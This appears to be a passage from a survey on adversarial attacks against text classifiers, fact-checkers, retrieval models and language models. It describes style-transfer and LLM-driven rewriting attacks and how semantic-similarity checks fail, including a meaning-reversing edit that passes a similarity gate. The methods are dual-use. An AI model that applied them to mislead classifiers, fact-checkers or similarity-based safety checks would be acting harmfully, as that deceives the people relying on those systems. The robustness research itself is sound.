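1. Use STRAP to write a paraphrase of x in each style.
2. Submit the paraphrases to the victim model one at a time.
3. If any of them change the answer, return the one closest to x, as measured by the cosine similarity of vectors from Sentence-BERT, a sentence encoder.
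4. If none do, change the random seed, write new paraphrases and try again, up to a limit of 50 queries.

The limit allows ten rounds of five styles. StyleAdv uses similarity only to rank the successful paraphrases and sets no minimum score. If only one paraphrase changes the victim model's answer, StyleAdv returns it, even if its meaning is far from the original. The attack therefore has no semantic constraint in the strict sense and depends on STRAP to preserve the meaning.

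In the example from Qi and colleagues, a reviewer calls a film about "hell houses" an eye-opener for anyone unfamiliar with Pentecostal practices. The victim model correctly labels the review positive. Of STRAP's five rewrites, it labels only the tweet version negative. That version begins "This eye-opener is for anyone who has no idea about pentacostal practices", which is still mild praise. STRAP made the praise more obvious in the other four by adding "great" before "eye-opener".

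### Success by task

Qi and colleagues attacked three kinds of classifier, which label the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), detect hate speech, and sort news stories into four topics (AG's News). They compared StyleAdv with SCPN and with the latent-space attack of Zhao and colleagues, which they call GAN, under the same limit of 50 queries. The results against BERT were as follows:

| Task | Attack | Attack success rate | Perplexity | Grammar errors |
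|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | GAN | 26.4% | 4,643.5 | 3.34 |
| Film reviews | SCPN | 52.8% | 553.2 | 3.20 |
| Film reviews | StyleAdv | 91.5% | 228.7 | 1.15 |
| Hate speech | SCPN | 6.6% | 223.1 | 3.37 |
| Hate speech | StyleAdv | 51.3% | 263.3 | 1.26 |
| News topics | SCPN | 33.0% | 343.7 | 4.51 |
| News topics | StyleAdv | 58.4% | 338.8 | 3.14 |

Qi and colleagues report GAN results for only one dataset because they could not train a usable autoencoder for the other two. This is a practical argument for STRAP, which does not need retraining for each classification task.

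StyleAdv has the highest success rate on every task and the lowest perplexity on all but hate speech. But the perplexity was computed with GPT-2, and STRAP's models are versions of GPT-2, so this measure probably favours StyleAdv. The grammar scores, which come from a separate grammar checker called LanguageTool, agree with the perplexity results. The success rates overstate StyleAdv's performance more than the perplexity does, since human annotators found that only about half of its adversarial film reviews kept their original sentiment.

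A success rate above 90 per cent is also possible when BERT misclassifies only a small share of restyled reviews, because the attack, like CAT-Gen's search, makes repeated attempts on each review. If BERT misclassified one rewrite in twenty, independently each time, fifty attempts would produce at least one error for 92 per cent of reviews, although real errors are unlikely to be independent.

The success of an attack also depends on the victim model. Although BERT and DistilBERT, a smaller model derived from it, are almost equally accurate at classifying unaltered news stories by topic (91.2 and 91.3 per cent), StyleAdv succeeded on 58.4 per cent of its attacks on BERT and 89.5 per cent of those on DistilBERT.

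### Why hate speech is harder to disguise

On hate speech, StyleAdv's success rate ranged from 31.0 to 59.0 per cent across the three victim models, while SCPN's never exceeded 7.6 per cent. Qi and colleagues suggest that the classifiers rely on particular abusive words, which paraphrasing seldom replaces, whether it changes the style or the syntax. They present this as a guess and did not test it.

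If the guess is right, the classifier will probably still detect hate speech in a rewrite that keeps the slur. Removing the slur may get the text classified as clean, but a reader might agree with that label. A lower success rate could therefore reflect a limit on how much a rewrite can change the wording without changing the correct label. Qi and colleagues collected human labels only for film reviews, so the validity of the hate-speech attacks is unknown.

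### Language models as rewriters

STRAP needs a collection of text and a separate trained model for every style. A modern language model can rewrite a text in almost any style when instructed, including styles that nobody has collected examples of. It can also consider earlier failures, whereas StyleAdv only draws another random version. *A Survey of Text Style Transfer* mentions an intermediate approach from 2024, in which style transfer supplies extra candidates to an optimisation algorithm that looks for the most effective adversarial example.

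*Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (Bethany, Choo and colleagues, 2026) uses two copies of GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. One rewrites a political claim, and the other uses the outcome to revise the instructions for the next attempt. The attack receives only a true-or-false verdict and is limited to ten attempts per claim. A rewrite counts only if it passes two automatic similarity thresholds, a check by GPT-4o that the central assertion is unchanged, and a check for readable English.

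The targets were fact-checking systems, which search for evidence before judging a claim. Verifact uses GPT-4o-mini, ICL uses a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, and Perplexity is a commercial service with live web search. ClaimBuster is an older system that finds evidence by matching words. The table gives attack success rates on a sample of 500 claims. The second column shows the most successful of four attacks that change words or characters, and the third shows the rewriting model without revised instructions.

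| Target | Best word or character attack | Rewriting alone | Rewriting with revised instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 1.2% | 14.6% | 20.0% |
| ICL | 3.9% | 20.1% | 30.4% |
| Verifact | 2.2% | 35.9% | 40.3% |
| ClaimBuster | 26.6% | 95.0% | 97.0% |

Revising the instructions helped most against ICL, adding about ten percentage points. It added little against ClaimBuster, where almost any rewording worked. ClaimBuster often reported too little information, which Bethany and colleagues counted as an error.

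The gap between rewriting and the older attacks is harder to interpret, because only the rewriting model could test every attempt on the real target. The older attacks need confidence scores, which these systems do not provide, so Bethany and colleagues ran them against a substitute classifier and applied the results to the real target. They argue that most of the gap comes from rewriting whole sentences, since rewriting alone already does far better than the word-level attacks. But rewriting alone also had access to the real target, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of that access from the effect of rewriting whole sentences.

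The successful rewrites were longer and harder to read than the original claims, and they contained more hedges, such as "might", "reportedly" and "potentially". Bethany and colleagues describe these changes as stylistic, but in fact-checking a hedge can change the correct label. A false claim that a senator took a bribe could become true if the rewrite said that the senator reportedly took it. The check on the central assertion should catch such cases, but GPT-4o both wrote the rewrites and performed the check. People helped set the similarity thresholds using other pairs of claims, but nobody checked the successful attacks, so their validity is unknown.

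### Adding sentences to mislead retrieval

Fact-checkers and many chatbots depend on a retrieval model to pick the few documents that the rest of the system uses. A dense retrieval model turns the query and each document into vectors and returns the documents whose vectors are closest to the query's. An attacker may want the model to return an unrelated document, for example to advertise a product.

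*SentAttack* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that swapping words rarely moves a low-ranked document far enough up the ranking. The attack first trains a substitute retrieval model on the rankings that the real system returns. It then finds documents typical of those relevant to the query, joins one of them to the attacker's document, and adjusts the wording with synonyms. On two collections of search queries and documents, it outperformed earlier attacks on dense retrieval, particularly for documents that started with a low rank.

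The attack works at the sentence level but does not transfer style. It keeps what the attacker's document says and adds other content, and Wei and colleagues do not require the result to look unaltered. There is also no correct label to preserve. Adding a relevant passage makes a document in one sense more relevant, so ranking it higher is less clearly an error than assigning a wrong sentiment label.

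### Recent models on fixed style rewrites

The victim models in StyleAdv's tests had at most 110 million parameters, and Qi and colleagues trained them for one task. General language models are far larger and are trained on many more kinds of text. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, August 2026) tested more than 120 of them on safety, security and privacy. In one test, the models had to identify the sentiment of texts in the style of the Bible, romantic poetry, Shakespeare and tweets. Each style comes in two versions, labelled p = 0 and p = 0.6. These labels match two of the sampling settings that Krishna and colleagues used, so the rewrites may come from a system like STRAP.

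The overall score is the average accuracy on these eight sets and two sets with changes to individual words. It ranged from 82.4 to 91.6 per cent for the twenty models with the best results across the whole study. Twelve of them scored as follows:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.6% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 90.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 89.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 89.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88.6% |
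| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.1% |
| GPT-4o | 86.9% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 86.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.2% |
| gpt-oss 120B | 85.0% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 83.7% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 82.4% |

Several of these are the smaller versions in their families, so the scores do not represent the strongest models available in late 2026.

Rewriting texts in another style caused more errors than changing individual words. GPT-5 mini scored 94.5 and 92.3 per cent on the two word-level sets, but 82.9 per cent on the Bible-style texts at p = 0.6. The table does not give accuracy on the unaltered texts, so some of these errors may have nothing to do with style. Others may be correct answers, if the rewriting changed the sentiment.

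Larger models are more accurate, up to a point. Within the Qwen3.5 family, accuracy rose from 66.4 per cent at 0.8 billion parameters to 79.8 at 2 billion and 86.5 at 27 billion. Training can undo this gain, as when Llama 3.1 8B scored 79.4 per cent but a version trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 scored 10.0. Deniz and colleagues attribute the drop to the smaller model copying another model's answers without ever receiving corrections on its own, which they say makes it overconfident and sensitive to small changes in the input. But guessing between positive and negative would score about 50 per cent, so a score of 10 suggests that the model also often failed to give a usable answer.

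### Rewritten scientific claims

*How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (Wu, Ho and colleagues, October 2026) tests a task that leaves less room for interpretation. A model receives a claim from a scientific paper and an image of a table or figure, and decides whether the image supports the claim. Every claim appears twice, once with the real image and once with an altered image that refutes it. Because the supported and refuted cases use the same wording, any effect of style cannot come from a difference between two sets of claims.

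A language model rewrote the claims in ways that researchers commonly ask for, such as correcting the grammar, improving the flow, or making the claims sound more convincing to reviewers or more cautious. In a separate test, it only inserted a single word into the claim. Wu and colleagues then gave the claims to eleven open-weight models with 2 to 38 billion parameters. They ran each model ten times per claim and used the share of "support" answers as the model's probability of support.

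Accuracy mostly held when the text was rewritten in another style. The clearest exception among the stronger models was Gemma 4 31B, which judged both versions of a claim correctly 61.0 per cent of the time with the original wording and 55.7 per cent with the cautious wording. Accuracy rose in a few cases, such as from 35.3 to 40.1 per cent for Kimi-VL when the rewriting improved the flow.

The probabilities moved more consistently. Cautious rewriting raised the probability of accepting claims that the image refuted in all eleven models, by 0.024 to 0.090. Inserting one cautious word, such as "approximately", had a smaller effect in the same direction in all eleven. Rewriting to impress reviewers made six of the models significantly less likely to accept supported claims. Correcting grammar and flow had little effect.

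Such shifts rarely change a verdict because most of the probabilities were already close to 0 or 1. If a model answers "support" in one run out of ten, raising that probability by 0.05 does not produce a majority. Wu and colleagues expect a larger effect on difficult or subjective cases, where the probability starts nearer to 0.5.

It is also unclear whether the shifts are mistakes. "Roughly 30 per cent" is true of more tables than "30 per cent", so a careful reader should accept it more readily. Wu and colleagues removed rewrites that placed a hedge before a number or a comparison, and the shifts remained, but they acknowledge that this filter cannot catch every change of meaning. Four researchers examined 282 altered claims and judged 81.8 per cent consistent with the original, so the meaning may have changed in nearly a fifth.

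### Random rewrites and deliberate search

Scores near 90 per cent on restyled text suggest that large models mostly no longer have the weakness StyleAdv exploited. A classifier that learned sentiment from about 7,000 film reviews has had little chance to learn how a favourable review would sound in Biblical English, while a general language model has been trained on plenty of both film reviews and Biblical English.

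But StyleAdv's success rates are not comparable with these accuracies, because StyleAdv keeps generating rewrites until one works, whereas Deniz and colleagues score each rewrite separately and Wu and colleagues use rewrites that were not selected for their effect. Average accuracy on such texts gives little indication of how a model would do against the hardest of several versions.

GPT-5 mini's error rates on the eight style sets range from 6.9 to 17.1 per cent. Suppose that every set contains the same sentences, and that an attacker may pick whichever of the eight versions works best. If the model's errors overlap as much as possible, the attacker finds an error for 17 per cent of the sentences. If the errors never overlap, the attacker finds one for 92 per cent, the sum of the eight error rates. The published averages are consistent with any figure between these two, and both figures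 include sentences that the model would have misread even without the rewriting.

Bethany and colleagues searched for rewrites that would mislead the system, and found them for 20 to 40 per cent of claims with only ten attempts per claim. This is the best evidence here that rewriting can still mislead systems built on large models. It is weakened by the fact that nobody confirmed that the successful rewrites kept their labels, and by the age of the language models involved, which are at least a generation old. Newer models might resist those rewrites better, but an attacker could also use a newer model to write them.

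More capable models can still be sensitive to wording. In the Qwen3-VL family, Wu and colleagues found that larger models reacted more strongly to both the cautious and the persuasive rewrites. They did not see this pattern across the other families and draw no general conclusion from it. They also cite earlier work in which language models rewrote scientific papers to get better scores from automated reviewers, and the scores rose. Their own rewrites were not designed to change the model's verdict, and they leave open whether claim verification would withstand rewrites that were. An attacker would choose claims the model was already unsure about, because a shift of 0.05 is enough to change the verdict on those.

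## How semantic similarity is measured and enforced

StyleAdv uses similarity only to rank its successful rewrites, so it may return a text with a different meaning. Most other attacks score the similarity between the original x and the candidate x′, and reject or penalise candidates that fall below a minimum. Overestimating similarity can let through a text whose meaning has changed, while underestimating it can block a faithful one. Underestimation is a particular problem for attacks that change style, because they deliberately replace many words.

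### Distance between words

A word-swapping attack can check each replacement separately by comparing word vectors, which a program learns from the words that tend to appear nearby. "Good" and "bad" appear near similar words, so their vectors are close even though their meanings are opposite. Counter-fitting adjusts the vectors to move antonyms apart and synonyms together. TextFooler takes its candidates from the nearest neighbours in a counter-fitted space and also requires a minimum cosine similarity.

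In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) used WordNet, a database of words and their senses, to classify the 30 nearest neighbours of each word that TextFooler had replaced in a set of news stories. On average, only 0.22 of the 30 were synonyms in the right sense, 1.01 were synonyms in the wrong sense, 1.55 were other forms of the same word, 0 were antonyms, and 27.22 were none of these.

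Counter-fitting therefore keeps out antonyms, but most of the words it leaves nearby are not synonyms. WordNet is a strict standard, since the only synonym it lists for "recommend" in the sense of praising something is "commend". Some of the 27 may be acceptable in context, although Chiang and Lee found that most were unrelated words.

A word vector also does not depend on the sentence the word appears in. "Urge" can replace "recommend" when a travel agent recommends staying at home, but not in "I highly recommend it". When an attack regenerates the whole sentence, there is also no fixed pairing of old and new words to compare.

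### Cosine similarity of sentences

Sentence encoders avoid the pairing problem by turning each text into a single vector. Most word-swapping attacks use the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), and *LBA* (2026) still uses it to report similarity. StyleAdv uses Sentence-BERT, which runs both sentences through the same BERT-based network. Many attacks apply USE only to the 15 words around a replacement. This keeps a long review from diluting the effect of one changed word, but it ignores changes elsewhere in the text.

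Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022), in *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, show that USE similarity scores can be too high. USE gives "This movie is so good" a similarity of 0.90 with "This movie is so bad" and 0.89 with "This movie is so tasty". They attribute this to the encoder's training, which includes predicting a sentence from its context, because sentences with opposite meanings often fit the same context. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) points to the usual definition of semantic similarity, which is based mainly on topic and ignores negation.

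Newer encoders can make the same error. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a program that checks whether a rewritten instruction still means the same as the original, flagging any rewrite whose cosine similarity to the original is below 0.60. Frias gave it 56 rewrites that changed the meaning and 15 that did not, and it accepted all 71. One instruction began "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness". Changing "Withhold" to "Administer" gave a similarity of 0.9608, while one of the faithful rewrites scored 0.869. Raising the threshold to 0.90 would have rejected that faithful rewrite while still accepting the dangerous one.

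### How a change of style lowers the score

Changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a change of style may replace most of its words. The effect on similarity scores is easiest to see with a simple encoder that only counts words. It represents each sentence as a list of word counts. If no word occurs twice in a sentence, the cosine similarity of two sentences is the number of words they share divided by the square root of the product of their lengths. The second pair below is Hu and colleagues' example of informal and formal style.

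| Original | Altered text | Meaning | Cosine of word counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| This movie is so good | This movie is so bad | Reversed | 4/√(5 × 5) = 0.80 |
| let's hang out on Sunday afternoon! | We will arrange a meeting on Sunday afternoon. | Much the same | 3/√(6 × 8) = 0.43 |

With a threshold of 0.7, an attack would keep the reversed sentence and discard the restyled one. A general similarity score can therefore give a low rating to the change that a style attack is meant to make. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because the restyled sentence is excluded at a much lower threshold than the reversed one.

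Frias found that the similarity scores of trained encoders still depend heavily on shared words, although an encoder should do better than word counts because it can learn that hanging out is a kind of meeting. In nine encoder set-ups, pairs with many words in common nearly always scored higher than pairs with few, whether or not the meaning had changed. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) reports a related effect in attacks written by language models. Llama-3-70B tended to write wordier texts with lower similarity scores, but these texts could still serve the attacker's purpose.

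The encoders contain some information about reversals. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original, the two best encoders scored the paraphrase higher 79 to 90 per cent of the time. But the best threshold shifted by 0.11 to 0.56 between high-overlap and low-overlap pairs. The tests used only ten pairs per condition and one annotator, but the results suggest that a better encoder could help word-swapping attacks, whose candidates all overlap heavily with the original. It would help style attacks less, because their candidates vary much more in how many words they keep.

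### Matching tokens

BERTScore compares individual tokens but uses vectors that depend on context, so "bank" gets different vectors in a sentence about rivers and one about loans. It pairs each token of x′ with the most similar token of x and averages the similarities to get a precision P. It does the same from x to x′ to get a recall R, and combines them as

F = 2PR / (P + R).

This handles paraphrase better than counting shared words. *Examining the Metrics for Document-Level Claim Extraction in Czech and Slovak* (2025) gives the example of "The cat sat on a mat." Word-overlap measures typically rate "The mat sat on a cat" as closer to it than "My cat sat on a rug."

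Averaging creates a different problem by giving one decisive word little weight. If "good" and "bad" have a similarity of 0.8 and every other token matches perfectly, a five-word sentence scores (4 + 0.8)/5 = 0.96, and a twenty-word sentence scores 0.99. *From Insight to Exploit* warns that an attack could pass a BERTScore check by replacing an adjective with its antonym, and concludes that neither BERTScore nor cosine similarity reflects the quality of adversarial texts well.

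### The likelihood of a paraphrase

Translation models offer another measure. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, translate x into Portuguese and French and back into English. The translation models give each possible result x′ a probability q(x′ | x), which is high if x′ both keeps the meaning and is plausible English. Their score is

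S(x, x′) = min(1, q(x′ | x) / q(x | x)).

The division makes scores for different sentences comparable. A sentence's good paraphrases share the probability, so each gets less when there are more of them. For example, q(x′ | x) might be 0.05 for a perfect paraphrase of one sentence and 0.40 for a perfect paraphrase of another, only because the first has more alternatives. If each original is as probable as its paraphrase, both ratios are 1.

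Ribeiro and colleagues accept x′ if S is at least 0.0008, a threshold they chose to match the judgements of crowd workers. A paraphrase can therefore be up to 1,250 times less probable than the original sentence. This limit is stricter than it sounds, because a sentence's probability is the product of its words' probabilities. If a rewrite contains six words that are each a quarter as likely as the originals, the ratio is 0.25⁶, or about 0.0002, which is below the threshold. A rewrite in Biblical English would probably fail for this reason, since the translation models were trained on sources such as news and the proceedings of the European Parliament.

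The accepted changes were small, averaging 9.0 characters on review sentences, compared with 43.3 for adversarial examples that people wrote. The score's rankings were also imperfect. Crowd workers judged the top-ranked adversarial candidate equivalent to the original for 26 per cent of review sentences. The figure rose to 33 per cent when people could choose from the top five candidates.

### Entailment in both directions

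One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. If x entails x′ and x′ entails x, they make the same claims. Testing only whether the original entails the rewrite would allow the rewrite to drop claims. For example, "The soup was wonderful and the service was slow" entails "The soup was wonderful", which leaves out the complaint. *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack* (2024) uses a two-way test, called mutual implication, as part of its attack's reward.

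In principle, this test suits style attacks well because it depends on what the sentences claim, not on which words they share. It would also detect some hedges, since "30 per cent" entails "roughly 30 per cent" but not the reverse.

In practice a language model has to judge the entailment, and it makes mistakes. Frias tried replacing the cosine check with such a model. On one set of instructions, the model ranked a faithful rewrite above a meaning-changing one 83 per cent of the time. On a second set, written in a separate session, it did so 53 per cent of the time (confidence interval 36 to 71 per cent), so it may have been no better than guessing. Entailment models can also be attacked. *Generating Content-Preserving and Semantics-Flipping Adversarial Text* (2022) attacked them, along with sentiment classifiers, using texts that reverse the meaning but leave the model's answer unchanged.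 A model with that weakness would be poor at detecting reversed meanings.

*A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* uses a weaker test, which rejects a paraphrase only if the estimated probability that it contradicts the original is 0.2 or more. One of its published attacks changes "The net sales decreased to EUR 49.8 million from EUR 59.9 million." to "Net sales were limited to EUR 49.8 million from EUR 59.", which changes the victim model's answer from negative to neutral. The new sentence no longer states that sales decreased, and it truncates the earlier figure.

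### Asking a language model

A general language model can compare two texts when instructed to. Yang, Hooi and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Bias into Bugs*, asked GPT-5 to rate, from −1 to 1, how well several kinds of stylistic edit preserved a text's meaning. The average rating was 1.000 for turning a text into a list, 0.887 for changing its sentiment and 0.717 for adding an appeal to authority.

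The order is reasonable because a list can keep every statement, while an appeal to authority adds a claim about who agrees. But a high score for general equivalence does not guarantee that the original label is still correct, especially when the attack changes a text's sentiment to fool a sentiment classifier. An average score also does not distinguish between most edits being slightly unfaithful and a few being very unfaithful.

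*LBA* measures how often GPT-4o's classification of an adversarial text matches the original text's correct label. This is closer to the definition of an adversarial example, since it tests the label directly and does not penalise a change of style as such. However, a text that misleads the victim model may also mislead GPT-4o. Equivalence judgements also call for caution, since SPARTA's checks included a language model's rating and still accepted many invalid paraphrases.

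### An encoder built from classifiers

Herel and colleagues tried to repair cosine similarity by changing the encoder. Their Semantics-Preserving-Encoder (SPE) combines seven small classifiers, trained on labelled data for tasks such as sentiment, emotion and entailment. Each classifier Cₖ turns a sentence S into a vector, and SPE averages them:

e(S) = (1/7) · Σₖ Cₖ(S).

SPE then computes cosine similarity as usual, with a threshold of 0.95. A sentiment classifier has to tell praise from criticism, so it should place "so good" and "so bad" far apart. SPE gives that pair a similarity of 0.63, compared with 0.95 for "so good" and "so tasty".

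To test SPE, Herel and colleagues ran TextFooler with different similarity checks. Five annotators rated 100 successful attacks from each combination from 1 to 4 for similarity of meaning. An attack counted as preserving the meaning if its average rating was at least 2.5. The human-checked rate in the table is the attack success rate multiplied by the share of rated attacks that preserved the meaning.

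| Data | USE, nominal | USE, human-checked | SPE, nominal | SPE, human-checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | 75.4% | 20.4% | 68.3% | 30.7% |
| Hate speech | 69.1% | 27.0% | 65.6% | 45.9% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 96.4% | 41.5% | 89.0% | 61.4% |
| Yelp | 90.5% | 7.2% | 87.4% | 36.7% |

With USE, TextFooler appears to succeed on nine in ten Yelp reviews, but only 8 of the 100 rated attacks kept the meaning. This is worse than the figure in the paper's abstract, which is that up to 70 per cent of texts should be discarded. BERTScore did no better than USE on three of the datasets, but it reached 37.5 per cent on hate speech.

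SPE has the highest human-checked rate on every dataset, at 1.2 to 5.1 times the rates of the other two measures. Its human-checked rate is still 20 to 51 percentage points below its nominal rate, although Herel and colleagues describe the drop as minimal, and 58 of the 100 rated Yelp attacks failed. The test also favours SPE on some of the data, because one of SPE's seven classifiers was trained on Yelp reviews and another on film reviews. This can't explain all of the improvement, since SPE also did better on hate speech, which none of its classifiers was trained to detect.

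When TextFooler uses the stricter settings that Morris and colleagues fitted to human judgements, most of its successful attacks preserve the original text's meaning, but few attacks succeed. The nominal success rate was at most 2.6 per cent with USE and between 8.2 and 12.6 per cent with SPE.

The choice of classifiers determines which differences SPE can detect. Herel and colleagues trained more than 40 and found that adding others to the best seven made the encoder worse. One omitted classifier had learned to tell formal English from slang, but it failed to separate antonyms from synonyms. In a style attack, it would also make formal and informal versions of the same sentence seem less similar. A similarity measure for style attacks should respond to content and ignore style, so building one involves the same separation that encoders with vectors s and c try to learn. An attack could compare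 only the content vectors of x and x′, but any style left in c would still lower the score, and changes to any content missing from c would go undetected.

### Filtering candidates during the search

The simplest way to enforce a similarity measure is to reject every candidate that scores below a threshold. In the usual word-swapping attack that Chiang and Lee describe, the program replaces one word, checks the new text against the constraints, and repeats until a text that passes them changes the victim model's answer.

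If a candidate's meaning has changed but its similarity score is too high, the filter accepts it, and later steps in the attack are unlikely to remove it. The filter can also reject a faithful candidate by scoring it too low, which leaves the search to try others that may be worse. These errors affect only the text under attack because the filter does not change the program that proposes candidates, so an attacker can replace a bad filter without retraining anything.

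### A penalty in the training loss

A generator can also learn to satisfy the measure. Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024), in *XVD*, start with a paraphrasing model and train it to maximise, for each original and rewrite,

α_v t(v) + α_s t(s) + α_e t(e) − α_KL t*(D_KL).

The four quantities are as follows:

- v is the drop in the victim model's confidence in the correct label.
- s is the cosine similarity according to Sentence-BERT.
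- e is the estimated probability that x entails x′.
- D_KL measures how far the generator has moved from the original paraphrasing model.

The weights α set the importance of each term, and another term encourages varied output. The function t(a) equals a below a threshold and 0 at or above it. Once a similarity term reaches its threshold, it stops affecting training, which can then focus on the victim model. Similarly, t* applies the D_KL penalty only above a threshold.

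All of this requires gradients, so the similarity and entailment models take weighted mixtures of word vectors as input, as in CAT-Gen. The final text consists of real words, so it may score differently from the mixtures.

An error in the similarity measure has wider effects in training than in filtering, because the generator learns from the measure. If Sentence-BERT gives a high score to rewrites that leave out a criticism, the generator can learn to leave out criticisms in every text. If Sentence-BERT scores restyled sentences too low, the gradients push the generator back towards the original wording. Because e tests entailment in only one direction, it does not penalize the generator for dropping information.

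A penalty also can't guarantee that the finished text meets the constraint. Roth and colleagues measured how often rewrites changed the victim model's answer, and how often they also met minimum scores for BERTScore, fluency and entailment. Against DistilBERT, 97 per cent of rewrites in an emotion-detection task changed the answer, and 87 per cent also passed the checks. In a task that involved telling subjective from objective sentences, the figures were 98 and 14 per cent. The checks are all automatic, so passing them doesn't show that a rewrite is valid.

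### A term in the search reward

Some attacks add similarity to the quantity that the search optimises. Li, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Text Generation by Search and Learning*, look for the text x′ that minimises

p(y | x′) + 0.01 · d + 0.1 · (1 − sim(x, x′)),

where p(y | x′) is the victim model's probability for the correct label, d is the number of changed words and sim is the similarity according to USE. They use simulated annealing, a search that accepts any improvement and sometimes accepts a worse text to avoid getting stuck.

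The weights set the penalty for lost meaning. Changing "good" to "bad" adds a penalty of 0.01 for the changed word and, with the USE score of 0.90, another 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.01. The swap improves the overall score if it lowers the victim model's probability for "positive" by more than two percentage points, which it almost certainly would. Correcting the similarity measure would not solve this, because even if USE gave the pair a similarity of 0, the penalty would be only 0.11. Li and colleagues guard against such swaps mainly by taking replacements from lists of related words. SPARTA's penalty on distance from the original code involves the same kind of trade-off.

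*A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* makes that trade impossible. It trains a paraphrasing model by reinforcement learning with the reward

r = max(0, min(α, η · δ · V)),

where V is the drop in the victim model's confidence, η scales it and α caps the reward. The factor δ is 1 if the paraphrase passes every check and 0 otherwise, so a text that fails one check earns nothing, however badly it misleads the victim model. The checks include the test for contradiction, a Sentence-BERT similarity of at least 0.8 and an estimate of whether the sentence is acceptable English. But a similarity of 0.81 earns as much as one of 0.99, and a text with a changed meaning can earn the full reward if it passes the checks.

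### Why optimisation finds the measure's errors

A similarity measure can be right about most of the candidates it accepts and still be wrong about most of the texts an attack returns. Suppose that 1,000 candidates pass an attack's similarity check, but the true label of 100 of them has changed. An accurate victim model will usually predict the new label, so suppose that its answer changes on 80 of the 100. Suppose also that it errs on 2 per cent of the 900 valid candidates, which gives 18 genuine adversarial examples. The attack then returns 98 texts, of which 82 per cent are invalid, although 90 per cent of the candidates that passed the check were valid.

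If a better victim model errs on only 0.5 per cent of the valid candidates, the invalid share rises to about 95 per cent. A check that was good enough with a weak classifier may therefore be inadequate with a strong one.

Training makes the problem worse because it makes rewrites that exploit the measure's errors more common. Rewrites that lower the victim model's confidence and pass the checks become more likely, even if they are invalid. An invalid rewrite can easily lower confidence in a label by removing the evidence for it. As long as the measure stays the same, nothing in the training discourages invalid rewrites that pass.

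*A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* shows this happening. With the original checks in place, the generator produced very short sentences and learned to soften a text by adding a phrase such as "however" or "nonetheless" at the start or end. The researchers then required the paraphrase to be within 30 characters of the original's length and barred it from adding such contrasting phrases. The sales example, with its missing decrease, shows that these rules left other gaps.

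Selection had a similar effect on the general rules that Ribeiro and colleagues extracted from their attacks, such as replacing "What" with "Which" before a noun. They kept a rule only if, according to their score, at least 90 per cent of its uses preserved the meaning, and then chose the rules that caused the most errors. Experts who reviewed 20 rules for each task accepted an average of 17.32 as preserving the meaning for sentiment analysis, but only 8.69 for questions about images. Ribeiro and colleagues attribute such failures to errors in the score.

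An attacker can check the finished texts with a second measure that wasn't used in the search. This helps only if the two measures make different errors. Roth and colleagues trained with Sentence-BERT and an entailment model, then evaluated with BERTScore and an entailment score. BERTScore wasn't used in training, but it too can give a high score when one changed word reverses a sentence's meaning.

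## Attack success against meaning and fluency

An attacker can nearly always fool a victim model more often by accepting texts that are less fluent or further from the original meaning, and several studies have measured how much the success rate rises.

### Success as a constrained search

Suppose an attack on a text x requires a similarity of at least τ. Let A(τ) be the set of rewrites that meet this minimum along with every other constraint. Raising the minimum can remove rewrites from the set but never add any, so

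A(τ₂) ⊆ A(τ₁) whenever τ₂ ≥ τ₁.

Let M(τ) be the share of originals for which A(τ) contains at least one rewrite that changes the victim model's answer. Any rewrite that succeeds under the stricter minimum τ₂ also succeeds under the looser minimum τ₁, so M(τ₂) ≤ M(τ₁). The same reasoning applies to a limit on changed words or on perplexity.

M is the success rate of a perfect search, which would examine every allowed text. Real attacks examine a few dozen or a few thousand texts, so their success rates fall short of M and don't necessarily drop every time a constraint tightens. A stricter filter might help a word-swapping attack by blocking an early change that wouldn't have led to a successful text. A better generator can raise an attack's success rate at every level of strictness, because it proposes more texts that are both allowed and misleading, but the rate can't exceed M.

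To compare six attacks fairly, *Elephant in the Room* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) tuned each until it reduced a sentiment classifier's accuracy to about the same level, then evaluated the texts they produced. As the attacks became stronger, the texts from all six became less fluent and kept less of the original content. One attack, FGM, adds noise to the word vectors and replaces each result with the nearest real word. In one test on short Yelp reviews, the victim model was 94.3 per cent accurate before the attack. When FGM reduced this to 92.3 per cent, its texts had a BLEU overlap of 65.9 with the originals, but at 82.2 per cent the overlap was only 16.3.

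### TextFooler

The best-known test of stricter constraints used TextFooler, the word-swapping attack that Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced. It goes through these steps:

1. Delete each word in turn and record how much the victim model's confidence in the correct label falls. Rank the words by this drop, leaving out stopwords.
2. For the highest-ranked word, collect up to 50 close neighbours in the counter-fitted vector space, and keep those that are the same part of speech.
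3. Put each one into the sentence, and discard it if the sentence's similarity score falls below a threshold.
4. If any remaining candidate changes the victim model's answer, return the one most similar to the original. Otherwise keep the candidate that lowers confidence most, and move on to the next word.

On IMDB film reviews, TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy from 90.9 to 13.6 per cent while changing 6.1 per cent of the words. Jin and colleagues had two native speakers judge samples of 100 texts, and concluded that the attack preserves meaning, grammar and the label people would give.

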